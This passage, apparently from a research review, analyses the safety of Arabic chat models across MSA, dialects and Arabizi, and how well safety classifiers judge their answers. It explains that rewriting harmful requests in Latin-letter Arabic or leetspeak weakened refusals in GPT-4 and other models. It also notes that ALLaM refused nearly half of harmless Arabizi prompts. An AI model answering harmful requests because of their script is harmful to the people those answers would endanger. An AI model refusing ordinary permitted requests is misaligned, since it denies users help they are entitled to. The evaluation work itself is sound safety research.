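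Qwen3Guard's refusal label did much worse in another check. Abdelnasser and colleagues compared a larger version of the safeguard with human labels on 1,440 responses to SalamahBench prompts, and it was right on only 72.6%. The agreement figures for the human annotators (90.8%, κ = 0.67) imply that they put about 83% of the responses in one class, almost certainly "not a refusal", so a judge that always gave that answer would have been right more often than Qwen3Guard.

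This may be partly because the researchers count a response as a refusal only if it gives no informative or relevant content, so a warning followed by general safety information would not qualify. Qwen3Guard probably counts many such responses as refusals. An H from this judge therefore partly measures how often models give safe but unhelpful answers.

### Unsafe answers that judges miss

The researchers also used the same 1,440 responses to test whether judges can recognise unsafe answers. They took 20 responses for each of the 12 kinds of harm in each of the six varieties, drawn equally from ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1. They aimed for a sample in which at least one safeguard had flagged about half the responses, because a random sample would have contained few unsafe answers. Two experts labelled each response, and a third person settled disagreements. The experts agreed on 85.8% of the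 responses (κ = 0.71).

The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Correct, of 1,440 | Unsafe answers caught, of 610 | Safe answers wrongly flagged, of 830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1,220 (84.7%) | 543 (89.0%) | 153 (18.4%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 941 (65.3%) | 143 (23.4%) | 32 (3.9%) |
| PolyGuard | 850 (59.0%) | 41 (6.7%) | 21 (2.5%) |
| Majority of the three | 976 (67.8%) | 174 (28.5%) | 28 (3.4%) |
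| Always "safe" | 830 (57.6%) | 0 | 0 |

PolyGuard was 59% accurate but missed 569 of the 610 unsafe answers. Labeling every answer safe would have been nearly as accurate. A majority vote of the three judges did worse than Qwen3Guard alone, because the two weak judges could outvote it.

Qwen3Guard was by far the best judge, but according to human raters, 22% of the responses it flagged were safe and 9% of those it passed were unsafe. These percentages don't apply directly to the whole benchmark, because the sample overrepresents flagged responses and the rarer kinds of harm.

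Judge errors make low rates especially uncertain. Qwen3Guard flagged 4.4% of ALLaM's responses as unsafe and 19.8% of Karnak's. If 22% of those flags were wrong and just 3% of the unflagged responses were unsafe, the true rates would be about 6% and 18%. Karnak would still be clearly worse, but its rate would be about three times ALLaM's instead of 4.5 times.

The three models replied in MSA 98.5% of the time, even though five-sixths of the prompts were in dialect, so the sample hardly tests how judges handle answers in dialect. The consistent use of MSA makes comparisons between dialects more trustworthy, because the judge read nearly the same kind of Arabic throughout. The result may not hold for newer models that answer in the user's dialect.

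The best evidence on how well models read dialect comes from prompt classifiers. Zaghouani and colleagues trained MARBERTv2, a language model built on Arabic tweets, to classify their prompts as safe or unsafe. It classified 87% of the Moroccan prompts correctly and at least 96% of the prompts in every other variety. Accuracy in one dialect is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another, and Moroccan may need its own check.

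#### Judges made for Arabic

FanarGuard, a safeguard built for Arabic, correctly labelled 101 of 120 responses (84%) from the same research, about the same accuracy as Qwen3Guard on the full sample. But 96 of the 120 were safe, and it identified only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones.

Ordinary Arabic chat models did poorly as judges too. When sorting responses into four classes (refusal, safe, controversial and unsafe), Karnak was right 59% of the time, ALLaM 51% and Fanar 47%. Sorting into four classes is harder than sorting into two, so these figures aren't comparable with the table. Fanar was right on 66% of Karnak's responses but only 38% of its own, so a developer who used a model to grade itself could get a very misleading result.

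#### GPT-5.2 as judge

Zaghouani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge in their test of seven models. One person relabelled 242 of the responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% (κ = 0.44). When they disagreed, it was more often GPT-5.2 that called the answer safe and the person who called it unsafe.

Readers can't use the 22% disagreement to correct the published rates. GPT-5.2 flagged only 60 of the 3,500 responses in the whole test, so a random sample of 242 would have contained about four flagged ones. With so few, κ could not have been much above 0.1 at this level of agreement. The reported κ is higher, so the sample must have contained many more flagged responses, and the paper doesn't report how the researchers chose it.

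The published rates are therefore too low by an unknown amount, and a few missed answers could rearrange the safest models.

### How the choice of judge changes a ranking

Abdelnasser and colleagues ran several judges on the same 49,620 responses from each model. The table shows the percentage of responses that each judge labeled unsafe, across MSA and all five dialects.

| Judge | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
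|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" as unsafe | 4.4 | 9.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, "unsafe" only | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| PolyGuard | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Majority of the three | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

PolyGuard completely reverses the order of the models. Karnak has the highest rate with every other judge and the lowest with PolyGuard, so someone who had used only PolyGuard would have recommended Karnak, which was probably the most dangerous model.

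The researchers treat ALLaM's first place as robust, but say the order of Fanar and Karnak depends on which safeguard is used as the judge. The table doesn't support this distinction, because PolyGuard is the only judge that disagrees in both cases. PolyGuard missed 93% of the unsafe answers in the human check, so it makes more sense to disregard it for both. ALLaM then ranks first, Fanar second and Karnak last.

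Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, a general-purpose model that supports Arabic, are too close to rank. Both answered only the MSA prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged 464 of Fanar's 8,270 responses and 466 of Falcon's, or 5.6% each. If only the "unsafe" label counts, Fanar looks safer (2.9% against 4.1%). Falcon looks slightly safer under Llama Guard 4, and Fanar looks safer under PolyGuard.

The rates also depend on how they are averaged. When each kind of harm has equal weight, Qwen3Guard's rate is 10.3% for Fanar 1 and 4.5% for Falcon. More than half of Fanar's answers in the small intellectual property category were flagged. The 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 had the highest rate of the three models with every judge, from 8.8% to 24.3%.

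The choice of judge can also change which dialect appears to have the highest unsafe-response rate. For Qwen 3.8, Moroccan Arabic had the highest rate according to Qwen3Guard (3.6%) and Llama Guard 4 (3.0%), but the lowest according to PolyGuard (0.5%).

### Machine-made prompts

GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi prompts in the Beirut test, and translation models wrote the dialect ones. Two annotators checked 30 prompts in each form and agreed on 85.8% of them (κ = 0.63). They rated 27 of the 30 prompts in each dialect natural or mostly natural, but only 22 each in Arabizi and noisy Arabic. Two Arabizi prompts and two noisy Arabic prompts were invalid or had changed in meaning.

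These samples are small, so the true share of natural Arabizi prompts could be between about 56% and 86%, which overlaps with the range for the dialects.

Awkward wording seems unlikely to explain the Arabizi results, because noisy Arabic had the same ratings yet lowered H far less. Changed meanings can't explain much either. At a rate of two in 30, about 14 of the 210 harmful prompts would have changed meaning. Even if all 14 had become harmless and the models had rightly answered them, H would have fallen by only about 7 points.

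The audit rated how GPT-4o-mini's Arabizi prompts read to people, so it can't show how closely they match the messages people type.

Translation quality looks better in SalamahBench, at least in Egyptian. Native speakers compared 120 Egyptian prompts with the MSA originals, ten for each kind of harm, and scored them from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 4.99 |
| Keeps the harmful intent as explicit as before | 4.98 |
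| Grammar | 4.97 |
| Sounds natural | 4.73 |
| Is genuinely Egyptian | 4.59 |

The score for harmful intent matters most, because a translator trained to be safe might soften a request without refusing it. Softer prompts would draw fewer unsafe answers and make a dialect look safer than it is, but there was almost no softening here. The lowest score is for whether the text is really Egyptian rather than MSA with a few Egyptian words. Prompts too close to MSA would reduce the measured difference between the two, so the Egyptian shifts may be slightly underestimated.

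The researchers are extending the audit to Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian and Lebanese, but have not yet reported results. The only scores they have for all five dialects are automatic: Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the chosen method's translations of 100 passages at 98.6 out of 100 for naturalness. The translator was another Gemini model, so the judge might miss the same errors. The largest unsafe-response rates in Moroccan, for example, therefore come from text that no native speaker is reported to have checked.

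### Prompts that may not be harmful

A test can also overstate harm if some of its "harmful" prompts have acceptable answers. Two experts independently judged whether 500 of SalamahBench's candidate prompts were harmful and agreed on 94.4% of them (κ = 0.82). Only one person judged each of the other 10,254. A second reader would have disagreed about roughly 570 of those if the rate of disagreement were the same as in the sample.

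The problem is more serious for political topics. In 2025, Ashraf and colleagues published an Arabic safety benchmark with about 5,800 prompts, roughly 3,100 of which concern the region. Abdelnasser and colleagues reused parts of it but classed six of its categories as not harmful, including human rights, regional issues and controversial historical events. Questions on these subjects may be sensitive, and some governments would prefer that chat models avoid them, but a factual answer wouldn't normally help anyone cause harm.

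A judge's criteria for a good answer can differ from those of the model's developers. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on that model family, describes instructions for writing safe training answers about regional disputes. The instructions call for balance, a fair account of each country's claims and support for peaceful solutions, with refusal as the last resort. A judge that expected a refusal would count a balanced answer as a failure and overstate the model's unsafe-response rate.

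Jais 2's training could also make its results on this benchmark look too good. The team expanded the benchmark's risk types into 30 finer ones, generated about 116,000 questions and answers to cover them, and then evaluated the model on the same benchmark. A low unsafe-response rate there would be weaker evidence of safety than the same rate on a benchmark that had not shaped the training.

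## Why a refusal learned in standard Arabic can fail in another form

The judges' errors are too small to explain the largest drops in refusals, so most of the change must come from the models. To give a harmful answer, a model has to understand the request and then answer it instead of refusing. Changing the form of the request can affect both steps, sometimes in opposite directions. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 misread many prompts in Latin letters, which kept its unsafe-response rate down. Among the prompts it understood, it gave harmful answers several times as often as it did in MSA.

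### Comprehension and refusal as two probabilities

The two steps form a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(the model understands the prompt) × P(harmful answer, given that it understands)

The first term is the comprehension rate and the second is the unsafe share. The formula assumes that a model never gives a harmful answer to a prompt it has misunderstood, which should be nearly true.

The five outcomes that Al Ghanim and colleagues counted are enough to estimate both terms. With the 520 transliterated prompts, GPT-4 misunderstood 149, only translated or converted 122, refused 186 and answered 63 harmfully. If a bare translation counts as understanding, the steps are:

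1. Prompts understood: 520 − 149 = 371
2. Comprehension rate: 371 ÷ 520 = 71.3%
3. Unsafe share: 63 ÷ 371 = 17.0%
4. Product: 71.3% × 17.0% = 12.1%, the published unsafe-response rate

If a translation does not count, GPT-4 understood 371 − 122 = 249 prompts, or 47.9%. The unsafe share is then 63 ÷ 249 = 25.3%, and the product is again 12.1%. The same steps give these figures for the other forms:

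| GPT-4 | Understood, counting translations | Unsafe share | Understood, not counting translations | Unsafe share | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 508 (97.7%) | 2.6% | 508 (97.7%) | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Arabizi with digits | 203 (39.0%) | 8.9% | 107 (20.6%) | 16.8% | 3.5% |
| Arabizi without digits | 279 (53.7%) | 19.0% | 221 (42.5%) | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| Transliteration | 371 (71.3%) | 17.0% | 249 (47.9%) | 25.3% | 12.1% |

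The true unsafe share probably lies between the two estimates. A model that turns a prompt into correct English has understood the words and had a chance to refuse. But the translation category also includes conversions into Arabic script, and Al Ghanim and colleagues found that some of these contained wrong words because GPT-4 had converted the text letter by letter. They don't report how many.

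The other categories are uncertain too. GPT-4 may have refused some prompts after recognising a single word, without understanding the request. If it understood none of the 69 transliterated prompts it flatly refused, the unsafe share would be between 21% and 35%. It may also have partly understood some of the prompts counted as misunderstood. But even if it had understood all 520 transliterated prompts, the unsafe share would equal the raw rate of 12.1%, almost five times the MSA figure. GPT-4's refusals were therefore weaker in transliteration however the responses are classified.

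Arabizi with digits is harder to judge. If GPT-4 had understood all of those prompts, its unsafe share would be 3.5%, too close to the 2.6% in MSA to show a difference. If the annotators labelled the misunderstandings correctly, the lower estimate of 8.9% has a 95% interval of about 5.7% to 13.6%. This does not overlap the MSA interval of 1.5% to 4.3%, although the intervals for the raw rates did overlap.

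Claude 3 Sonnet's refusals held up better, with at most about 7% of responses unsafe. It understood about 48% of the prompts in Arabizi with digits, 67% without digits and 93% in transliteration. It translated so few prompts that the two ways of counting give almost the same results.

The formula describes harmful answers, but a model can refuse a prompt without understanding it. In the Beirut test, ALLaM refused 45% of harmless Arabizi prompts, so some of its refusals of harmful ones probably had little to do with their content. A model can have a low unsafe-response rate because it understands harmful prompts and refuses them, because it doesn't understand them, or because it refuses whatever looks unfamiliar.

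### Better reading could raise or lower the risk

Suppose a later version of GPT-4 read Arabizi with digits as well as it reads MSA, and so understood 508 of the 520 prompts. If the unsafe share stayed between 9% and 17%, the number of harmful answers would rise from 18 to between 45 and 85. If the share fell to its MSA level, the number would drop to 13. Better reading would therefore make the model safer only if the unsafe share fell below 3.5% (18 ÷ 508), less than half of the lower estimate.

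Better comprehension might well reduce the share of harmful answers, since a model that understands a request is more likely to recognise that it is harmful. Claude's unsafe share was lowest in transliteration, the Latin form it read best. GPT-4 also read transliteration best, yet gave its most harmful answers there. But when Al Ghanim and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to convert transliterated prompts before answering them, misunderstandings and harmful answers both fell. GPT-4 evidently could recognise many of these requests as harmful once it understood them. The instructions also changed how it approached the task, so the improvement can't be attributed to comprehension alone.

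### What misunderstanding explains

Misunderstanding accounts for most of the drop in GPT-4's refusals in Arabizi, but for very few of its harmful answers. In Arabizi with digits, GPT-4 refused 406 fewer prompts than in MSA and misunderstood 305 more. In transliteration, it refused 309 fewer than in MSA but misunderstood only 137 more, translated 122 more and gave 50 more harmful answers. These are net changes, so they don't show how the response to each prompt changed.

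The English leetspeak prompts are a cleaner test because GPT-4 could read them. It misunderstood only 5 of the 520, about as many as in ordinary English (3). Its refusals still fell from 515 to 356, and its harmful answers rose from 2 to 18. The unsafe share rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, or to 4.8% if translations don't count as understanding. Misunderstanding can't explain this change. Unusual spelling weakened GPT-4's refusals even in English, the language that safety training covers best.

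The share of unsafe answers in leetspeak is still far below the 17% to 25% in transliteration. Part of the difference may come from Arabic itself, since GPT-4's unsafe share was already about six times as high in ordinary MSA as in ordinary English. But that ratio is very rough because it is based on only two harmful answers in English.

### Safety training that covers fewer forms

One explanation for these weaker refusals is what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* (2023). They argue that a model's general training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training, so it can understand and act on a request written in a form that its safety training doesn't cover. Their examples included leetspeak and a standard text encoding, but Al Ghanim and colleagues note that *Jailbroken* tested only languages written in Latin letters.

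Arabic fits this explanation well. Large collections of web text contain a lot of Arabizi from social media and some transliteration from language courses and library records, while published descriptions of Arabic safety training mostly concern MSA. The shares of unsafe answers GPT-4 gave to prompts in Latin letters are about what the explanation predicts. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's safety training data, so nobody outside the company can check which forms of Arabic it included.

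Gaps in safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because refusals do carry over to forms that the training probably left out. Claude refused 90% of the transliterated prompts, although few developers would have written safety examples in that form. When Zbib and colleagues retrained their five models to refuse harmful prompts in MSA, refusals in Arabizi rose as well. Leaving a form out of safety training makes failure more likely, by an amount that depends on the model.

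Yong and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures in languages other than English to mainly English training data and safety training that neglected those languages. Al Ghanim and colleagues accept that this may apply to Arabizi and transliteration, but think it very unlikely for MSA. They suspect the main cause is too little non-English adversarial training, meaning training on prompts designed to defeat refusals. They did not run an experiment to separate the two causes, which would require training copies of one model on different data.

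The SalamahBench results suggest that it matters which subjects refusal training covers, as well as which forms of Arabic. In dialect, Qwen 3.8's unsafe-response rate rose steeply on intellectual property but stayed very low on privacy. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model was reading the same dialects in both cases. More probably, Qwen had learned to refuse privacy requests firmly enough to keep refusing them in dialect, but requests for copyrighted text less firmly.

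ALLaM 2 had a similar imbalance. Abdelnasser and colleagues report that its average unsafe-response rate over the five dialects was lower than in MSA for nine of the eleven kinds of harm, with intellectual property the clearest exception. The lower rate for weapons could mean that ALLaM refused more of those requests in dialect or understood fewer of them, and the rate alone can't show which.

### Refusals tied to particular words

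Al Ghanim and colleagues hypothesize that the models had learned to connect particular words with particular replies. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a surface feature that usually accompanies the right response instead of on the meaning. The evidence is that GPT-4 claimed to be a Google assistant after certain Arabic phrases, and Claude gave copyright notices after certain combinations of transliterated words. If ordinary refusals also depend on familiar words, writing those words in Latin letters could prevent a refusal even when the model understands them.

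In MSA, GPT-4 gave 479 flat refusals and 16 that offered advice or a safe alternative. In transliteration, it gave 69 flat refusals and 117 with advice or an alternative. Familiar wording may be enough to trigger a flat refusal, whereas offering advice requires some grasp of the request's meaning. The figures would also fit a gap in safety training, if GPT-4 fell back on more general behavior where its trained refusals didn't apply.

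A word association can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude cited copyright in 22 of its flat refusals of transliterated prompts. In the worst case, if it had answered all 22 harmfully, its unsafe share in transliteration would have been 7.6% instead of 3.1%. Claude would probably have refused many of them anyway.

Other results suggest that script matters more than vocabulary, at least in the models tested. Dialect changes many of the words in a prompt and noisy Arabic changes their spelling, but both lowered H far less than Arabizi did in most of the Beirut models. The 2024 test changed only the script and kept the MSA vocabulary, and GPT-4's refusals still fell sharply.

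Shortcut learning and narrow safety training are hard to tell apart because they can describe the same failure. A model that learned refusals only from prompts in Arabic script was never trained to connect the Latin spelling of a harmful word with a refusal. The difference matters for repairs because a developer could fix a few missing words with a modest number of examples, while a model that doesn't apply its judgement of harm to Latin-letter Arabic at all needs broader training.

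### How well models read Arabizi

A separate test of reading ability would make estimates of the comprehension rate much more reliable. Al Almaoui and colleagues designed one using harmless text. They had several models translate Arabizi into both MSA and English, then assessed the translations with human evaluators and automatic metrics. They chose Lebanese text to represent the Levantine dialects, Algerian to represent the Maghrebi dialects, and Egyptian because it is widely used and understood.

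Two of their questions bear on refusals: which dialects models translate best, and whether they translate better into English than into MSA. A model that reads Egyptian Arabizi well and Algerian Arabizi badly could have a higher unsafe-response rate in Egyptian even if its tendency to refuse were the same in both. If a model interprets Arabizi better through English, its English safety training may matter more for Arabizi than its Arabic safety training, but nobody appears to have tested this.

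Al Almaoui and colleagues were interested in translation for gisting, which means getting the general sense of a text without a polished translation. A model that gets the gist of a harmful request may understand enough to answer it but miss the word that marks it as harmful. Faulty letter-by-letter conversions could have the same effect, and Al Ghanim and colleagues suspect that they caused some of GPT-4's harmful answers. The two-step formula is too simple for such cases, because the model understands only part of the prompt.

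Some newer models seem to handle Arabizi well. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tested a larger version of ALLaM through HUMAIN Chat, a Saudi chat service. It reports near-perfect fluency and accuracy on tasks that mixed Arabic with English or Arabizi, and separately reports that the model reliably declined harmful instructions, including in jailbreak tests. These results don't establish that the model refuses harmful requests written in Arabizi. Mismatched generalisation could affect a model that is good at both Arabizi and refusing in MSA, because poor comprehension would no longer keep it from answering the harmful requests it fails to refuse.

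None of the refusal studies appears to have tested the same models on translating harmless text in the same written forms. Such a test would be fairly easy to run and would show whether a low unsafe-response rate comes with good or poor comprehension of the form in general. It would not measure comprehension of each harmful prompt.

### Answers in MSA to prompts in dialect

The language of the answers gives some indirect evidence about how well models understand dialect. Two experts who labelled 1,440 responses for SalamahBench also recorded the variety of Arabic in each. In the final labels, 1,418 responses (98.5%) were in MSA. Since 240 of the prompts were themselves in MSA, at least 1,178 of the 1,200 dialect prompts (98.2%) were answered in MSA.

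Of the other 22 answers, 15 were in Moroccan Arabic, 4 in Egyptian, 2 in Lebanese and 1 in Syrian. ALLaM wrote 13 of the Moroccan ones. This breakdown is rough, because the experts disagreed about the variety of 27 responses, more than the total that ended up labelled as dialect. The main result is much firmer, because even if all 27 are excluded, both experts must have independently labelled at least 1,391 responses (96.6%) as MSA.

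The models may understand dialect and, in effect, convert it to MSA before they answer. A refusal learned in MSA would then apply to dialect requests too, which would help explain why dialect has a smaller effect than Arabizi. There is direct evidence that the models often understood dialect prompts. The experts judged 610 of the responses unsafe, and at most 240 of those could have answered MSA prompts. At least 370 were therefore harmful answers to dialect prompts, which a model could hardly have written without understanding the request.

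The language of an answer is much weaker evidence by itself. A model can write a stock refusal or an irrelevant reply in perfect MSA without having understood the question. Models may also answer in MSA because most of their Arabic training answers were in it. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* treats this default to MSA as a weakness. It attributes the model's uneven performance across dialects to imbalances in the training data, and suggests that training on text labelled by dialect could help the model tell dialects apart instead of reverting to MSA.

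Answering in MSA does not protect a model either. Karnak, one of the three models in the sample, had an unsafe-response rate that rose in every dialect. The sample overrepresents flagged responses, so it is a limited guide to ordinary behaviour. It also excludes Qwen 3.8, which had one of the largest dialect shifts, and contains no Arabizi.

Al Ghanim and colleagues print a few exchanges in which GPT-4 and Claude reply to Arabizi and transliterated prompts in formal Arabic. In one, GPT-4 gives a harmful answer to a request that it had refused in MSA. The model could read enough of the Latin letters to respond, and it wrote the harmful answer in the same formal Arabic it had used to refuse.

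## Why safety training rarely includes Arabizi, dialect or mixed text

Published accounts of Arabic safety training mostly describe examples in MSA, which is one likely reason refusals weaken in other forms. Developers of Arabic models know that people write in dialect and Arabizi, and at least one team trains on both for ordinary tasks, but harmful examples are harder to get. Most are English prompts machine-translated into MSA. Producing them in other forms requires native writers for each dialect and, because Arabizi has no standard spelling, decisions about how to spell it. Developers can reasonably doubt that the effort is worthwhile for dialect, where the measured gap in refusals is usually small, but that doubt is harder to defend for Arabizi.

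### What developers have disclosed

Jais 2 is a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and two companies, Inception and Cerebras. In *Jais 2*, the developers give these figures for their training data:

| Part of the data | Size | Forms of Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| All Arabic pretraining text | 624 billion tokens | no overall breakdown |
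| Curated dialect text within it | about 600 million tokens | 17 varieties, mainly Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi and Emirati |
| Moroccan instructions | 458,000 | Arabic and Latin letters |
| Egyptian instructions | 1.85 million | Arabic and Latin letters |
| Offensive-language examples | 136,393 | several dialects, with explanations in MSA |
| Safety questions and answers | about 116,000 | not specified |

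Curated dialect text makes up about 0.1% of the Arabic pretraining text, although the rest probably contains uncounted dialect. The instruction data covers dialect much better. It includes exercises in converting Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic between Arabic and Latin letters, so the developers clearly wanted the model to read Arabizi.

The last two rows are the safety data. The offensive-language examples come from 30 public datasets, which include many social media posts. Each example asks whether a sentence is offensive, and the target answer explains why or why not. These examples train the model to recognise insults in dialect, but not to refuse requests for help with a crime. The developers started with 205,125 samples and lost a third of them, partly by dropping those where an AI annotator disagreed with the original label. They don't break the losses down by dialect, though an annotator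 that misreads a dialect post is more likely to disagree with its label.

Software generated the 116,000 safety questions and answers. About 50,000 cover general risks such as misinformation and malicious use, and about 66,000 cover politics, human rights and other sensitive subjects in the region. The description of this set doesn't specify the variety of Arabic or the script.

Only one other part of the disclosed data clearly combines dialect with safe answers. The developers used Moroccan social media posts to generate examples for six tasks, one of which is writing a "safe response", but they don't say how many examples that task has. They mention no equivalent for Egyptian, although the English material they translated into Egyptian may contain some refusals.

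*Fanar 2.0* (2026), the report on the current version of Fanar, lists a separate safety filter, FanarGuard, that the first version lacked. FanarGuard has 4 billion parameters and checks for harm and cultural fit. A developer can extend a filter to new forms of Arabic without retraining the chat model, but the filter needs labelled examples in those forms too.

Abdelnasser and colleagues looked at the public documentation for Fanar and ALLaM and found more about cultural and linguistic fit than about training against particular harms. They conclude that Arabic models still largely inherit their safety from English-centred practice. This seems too sweeping for Jais 2, given its 66,000 examples on regional subjects, but it fairly describes where most harmful prompts come from.

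### From English into MSA

The quickest way to get thousands of harmful Arabic prompts is to translate an English collection. Zbib and colleagues did this with BeaverTails, using a set of English–Arabic translation models called Hala. They needed no native speakers to write prompts, but the harmful examples contained no dialect or Arabizi. The Jais developers also translated English data where Arabic was scarce.

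Arabic safety tests have much the same origins. Abdelnasser and colleagues reviewed six collections with harmful Arabic prompts: RTP-LX, PGPrompts, the 2025 benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues, AraSafe, X-Safety and LinguaSafe.

| Collection | Harmful Arabic prompts | Where they came from | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 1,050 | English, mostly rewritten by native speakers | Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi, but 1,000 prompts have no label |
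| PGPrompts | 754 | English, machine-translated | none |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 3,888 | Chinese, translated by people via English | some adapted for Egypt, no labels |
| AraSafe | 1,254 | written in Arabic | mostly MSA, no labels from the writers |
| X-Safety | 2,800 | English, machine-translated and then corrected | none |
| LinguaSafe | 4,030 | mostly English, machine-translated and then checked | none |

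Together the six datasets contain 13,776 harmful prompts, and at most 50 have a dialect label from their writers. Only AraSafe consists entirely of prompts originally written in Arabic, and the automatic dialect identifier its creators used sorts prompts only into broad regions.

SalamahBench includes prompts from RTP-LX, AraSafe and the benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues, some of which people wrote in dialect. It used Gemini to convert the prompts to MSA and then into the five dialects, so a sentence that an Egyptian wrote in Egyptian was machine-translated twice before it was in Egyptian again. This matters more for training than for testing, because a model trained on these prompts would mostly learn to recognise Gemini's version of the dialect.

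The tests also influence what developers notice. The Jais developers measured how well their models translate dialects, identify them and answer knowledge questions in them. For safety, they used AraSafe, the benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues, and AraTrust, a set of 522 multiple-choice questions. They report no safety score for any dialect. A developer who sees only an overall Arabic safety score has little reason to pay for harmful examples in Moroccan Arabic.

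### What the other forms cost

#### Spelling

Arabizi has no official spelling, so the number of possible versions of a sentence grows quickly with its length. In the Egyptian sentence for "How are you this morning?", the first word could be *3amel*, *3amil* or *amel*, and the last *essob7*, *elsobh* or *el sob7*. If each of the four words has three plausible spellings, the sentence has 3⁴ = 81 versions. A twenty-word message would have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

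No training set could cover every spelling variant, but it doesn't need to, since models can handle misspelled English without having seen every misspelling. The greater difficulty is quality control. An editor can check an MSA translation against grammar books and dictionaries, but for Arabizi a developer has to choose a dialect, decide how often to use digits, and allow for Moroccans who follow French spelling conventions.

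Software can write Arabizi, but it makes mistakes. In the Beirut audit, 2 of 30 prompts were faulty. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 prompts would contain about 670 faulty ones, each paired with a refusal that may no longer fit. The sample is far too small to give a precise rate, but a developer would need someone to check the prompts.

#### Translators that refuse

Many translation models are chat models with their own safety training, so they sometimes refuse to translate a harmful prompt. During the making of SalamahBench, Gemini refused 157 of 41,350 dialect translations (about 0.4%), and Abdelnasser and colleagues recovered nearly all of the refused translations.

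Refusals by a translation model are a nuisance for developers who check for them, and developers who don't check lose prompts without noticing. PGPrompts lost part of its Arabic section because its translation model declined some prompts, and Abdelnasser and colleagues warn that such losses leave a collection with milder content. Abdelnasser and colleagues used another model to detect the refusals. The refusal rate could be higher for other translation models, or for translation into Arabizi, which they did not attempt.

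#### Native writers

Writing harmful prompts in dialect from scratch avoids machine translation but needs people from each region. For ArabicDialectSafety, Zaghouani and colleagues used a qualification test to choose annotators, divided them into four regional teams, each with a leader, and gave them two training sessions. Annotators checked one another's prompts, and about 11% of the examples needed discussion or a decision by a team leader. Because the material was disturbing, the researchers limited the length of annotation sessions and let annotators skip prompts or withdraw at any time.

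Even so, the result is lopsided:

| Variety | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 9,776 | 1,843 | 11,619 |
| Syrian | 3,655 | 1,535 | 5,190 |
| Moroccan | 1,741 | 652 | 2,393 |
| Egyptian | 2,061 | 203 | 2,264 |
| Palestinian | 1,201 | 400 | 1,601 |
| Algerian | 785 | 199 | 984 |

MSA has over twelve times as many harmful prompts as Algerian, and Gulf Arabic is missing. The harmless prompts in Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian are all in the adult-content category. The Egyptian part therefore has no harmless questions about self-harm, for example, and a model trained on it could easily learn to refuse every Egyptian question on the subject, including one from someone looking for help.

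Training data outside safety is also uneven across dialects. Standards bodies recognise more than 30 kinds of Arabic. The Jais developers considered it impractical to teach a model all of them, so they chose widely spoken dialects with enough data. They list twelve dialects, but the translation datasets they itemise have training pairs for only six. Moroccan has about 78,000 pairs, Gulf about 9,300 and Algerian about 8,300. A dialect that starts with little data is likely to stay behind, because developers build on existing data.

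Licences are another obstacle. Zaghouani and colleagues plan to release ArabicDialectSafety only for non-commercial use by verified researchers at academic or research institutions. That is a sensible precaution for nearly 20,000 harmful prompts, but it would prevent companies from training commercial chat services on these dialect prompts written by native speakers. Abdelnasser and colleagues release SalamahBench only on request.

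#### Mixed text

Developers have hardly any safety data to translate or extend for Arabic mixed with English. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may not capture the mixing that people do online, and developers who wanted to add mixed prompts would have little evidence about which mixtures matter. Mixed material does exist for other purposes, such as the 4,746 training pairs in the Jais 2 translation data that come from Egyptian Arabic interviews, which researchers collected partly to study code-switching.

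### The case for training mainly in MSA

Developers have some good reasons to train mainly in MSA. Refusals learned in MSA partly carry over to other forms. Retraining on harmful prompts in MSA raised the five Beirut models' refusal rates for harmful Arabizi prompts by 5 to 13 percentage points. Many harmful expressions are also the same or nearly the same in dialect and MSA. Zaghouani and colleagues wrote separate dialect versions mostly where the wording really differed.

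The measured gap for dialect is also small on average. None of the open models in SalamahBench's dialect test gave more than about five more unsafe answers per hundred harmful prompts in dialect than in MSA, and ALLaM 2 gave no more. Some Arabic answers counted as unsafe may also be harmless. Ashraf and colleagues reported that models were much more vulnerable in Arabic than in English, but when the Jais developers repeated the evaluation and read a random sample of the answers, they found that many of those labeled unsafe were harmless. The developers had an interest in that conclusion, and they don't report how many answers they read or what share was harmless. But their finding fits the evidence that judges often mislabel Arabic answers.

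Extra refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a company may worry more about annoying thousands of customers than about a few additional harmful answers.

These arguments are strongest for dialect in Arabic script. In the Beirut test, three of the five models refused fewer than 55% of harmful Arabizi prompts even after training in MSA. Zbib and colleagues consider the lack of Arabizi in the training data a plausible cause, but they can't confirm it without also training on native Arabizi. Without that experiment, developers can't estimate how much Arabizi data would help.

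A high average can also overstate how well training carries over between dialects. The classifier that Zaghouani and colleagues trained on all six varieties correctly classified 96% of the Algerian prompts, although only 689 of its 16,836 training examples were Algerian. But it could have separated these prompts by subject without judging harm, because every harmless Algerian prompt is in the adult-content category and every harmful one is outside it.

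Concern about over-refusal isn't a good reason to leave Arabizi out either. ALLaM and Llama refused nearly half of the harmless Arabizi prompts in the Beirut test before any extra training. A developer could also keep the number of refusal examples the same and rewrite some of them, along with some of the harmless examples, in dialect or Arabizi. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would avoid the simplest version of the problem, in which each new form adds more refusal examples.

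### How many people write this way

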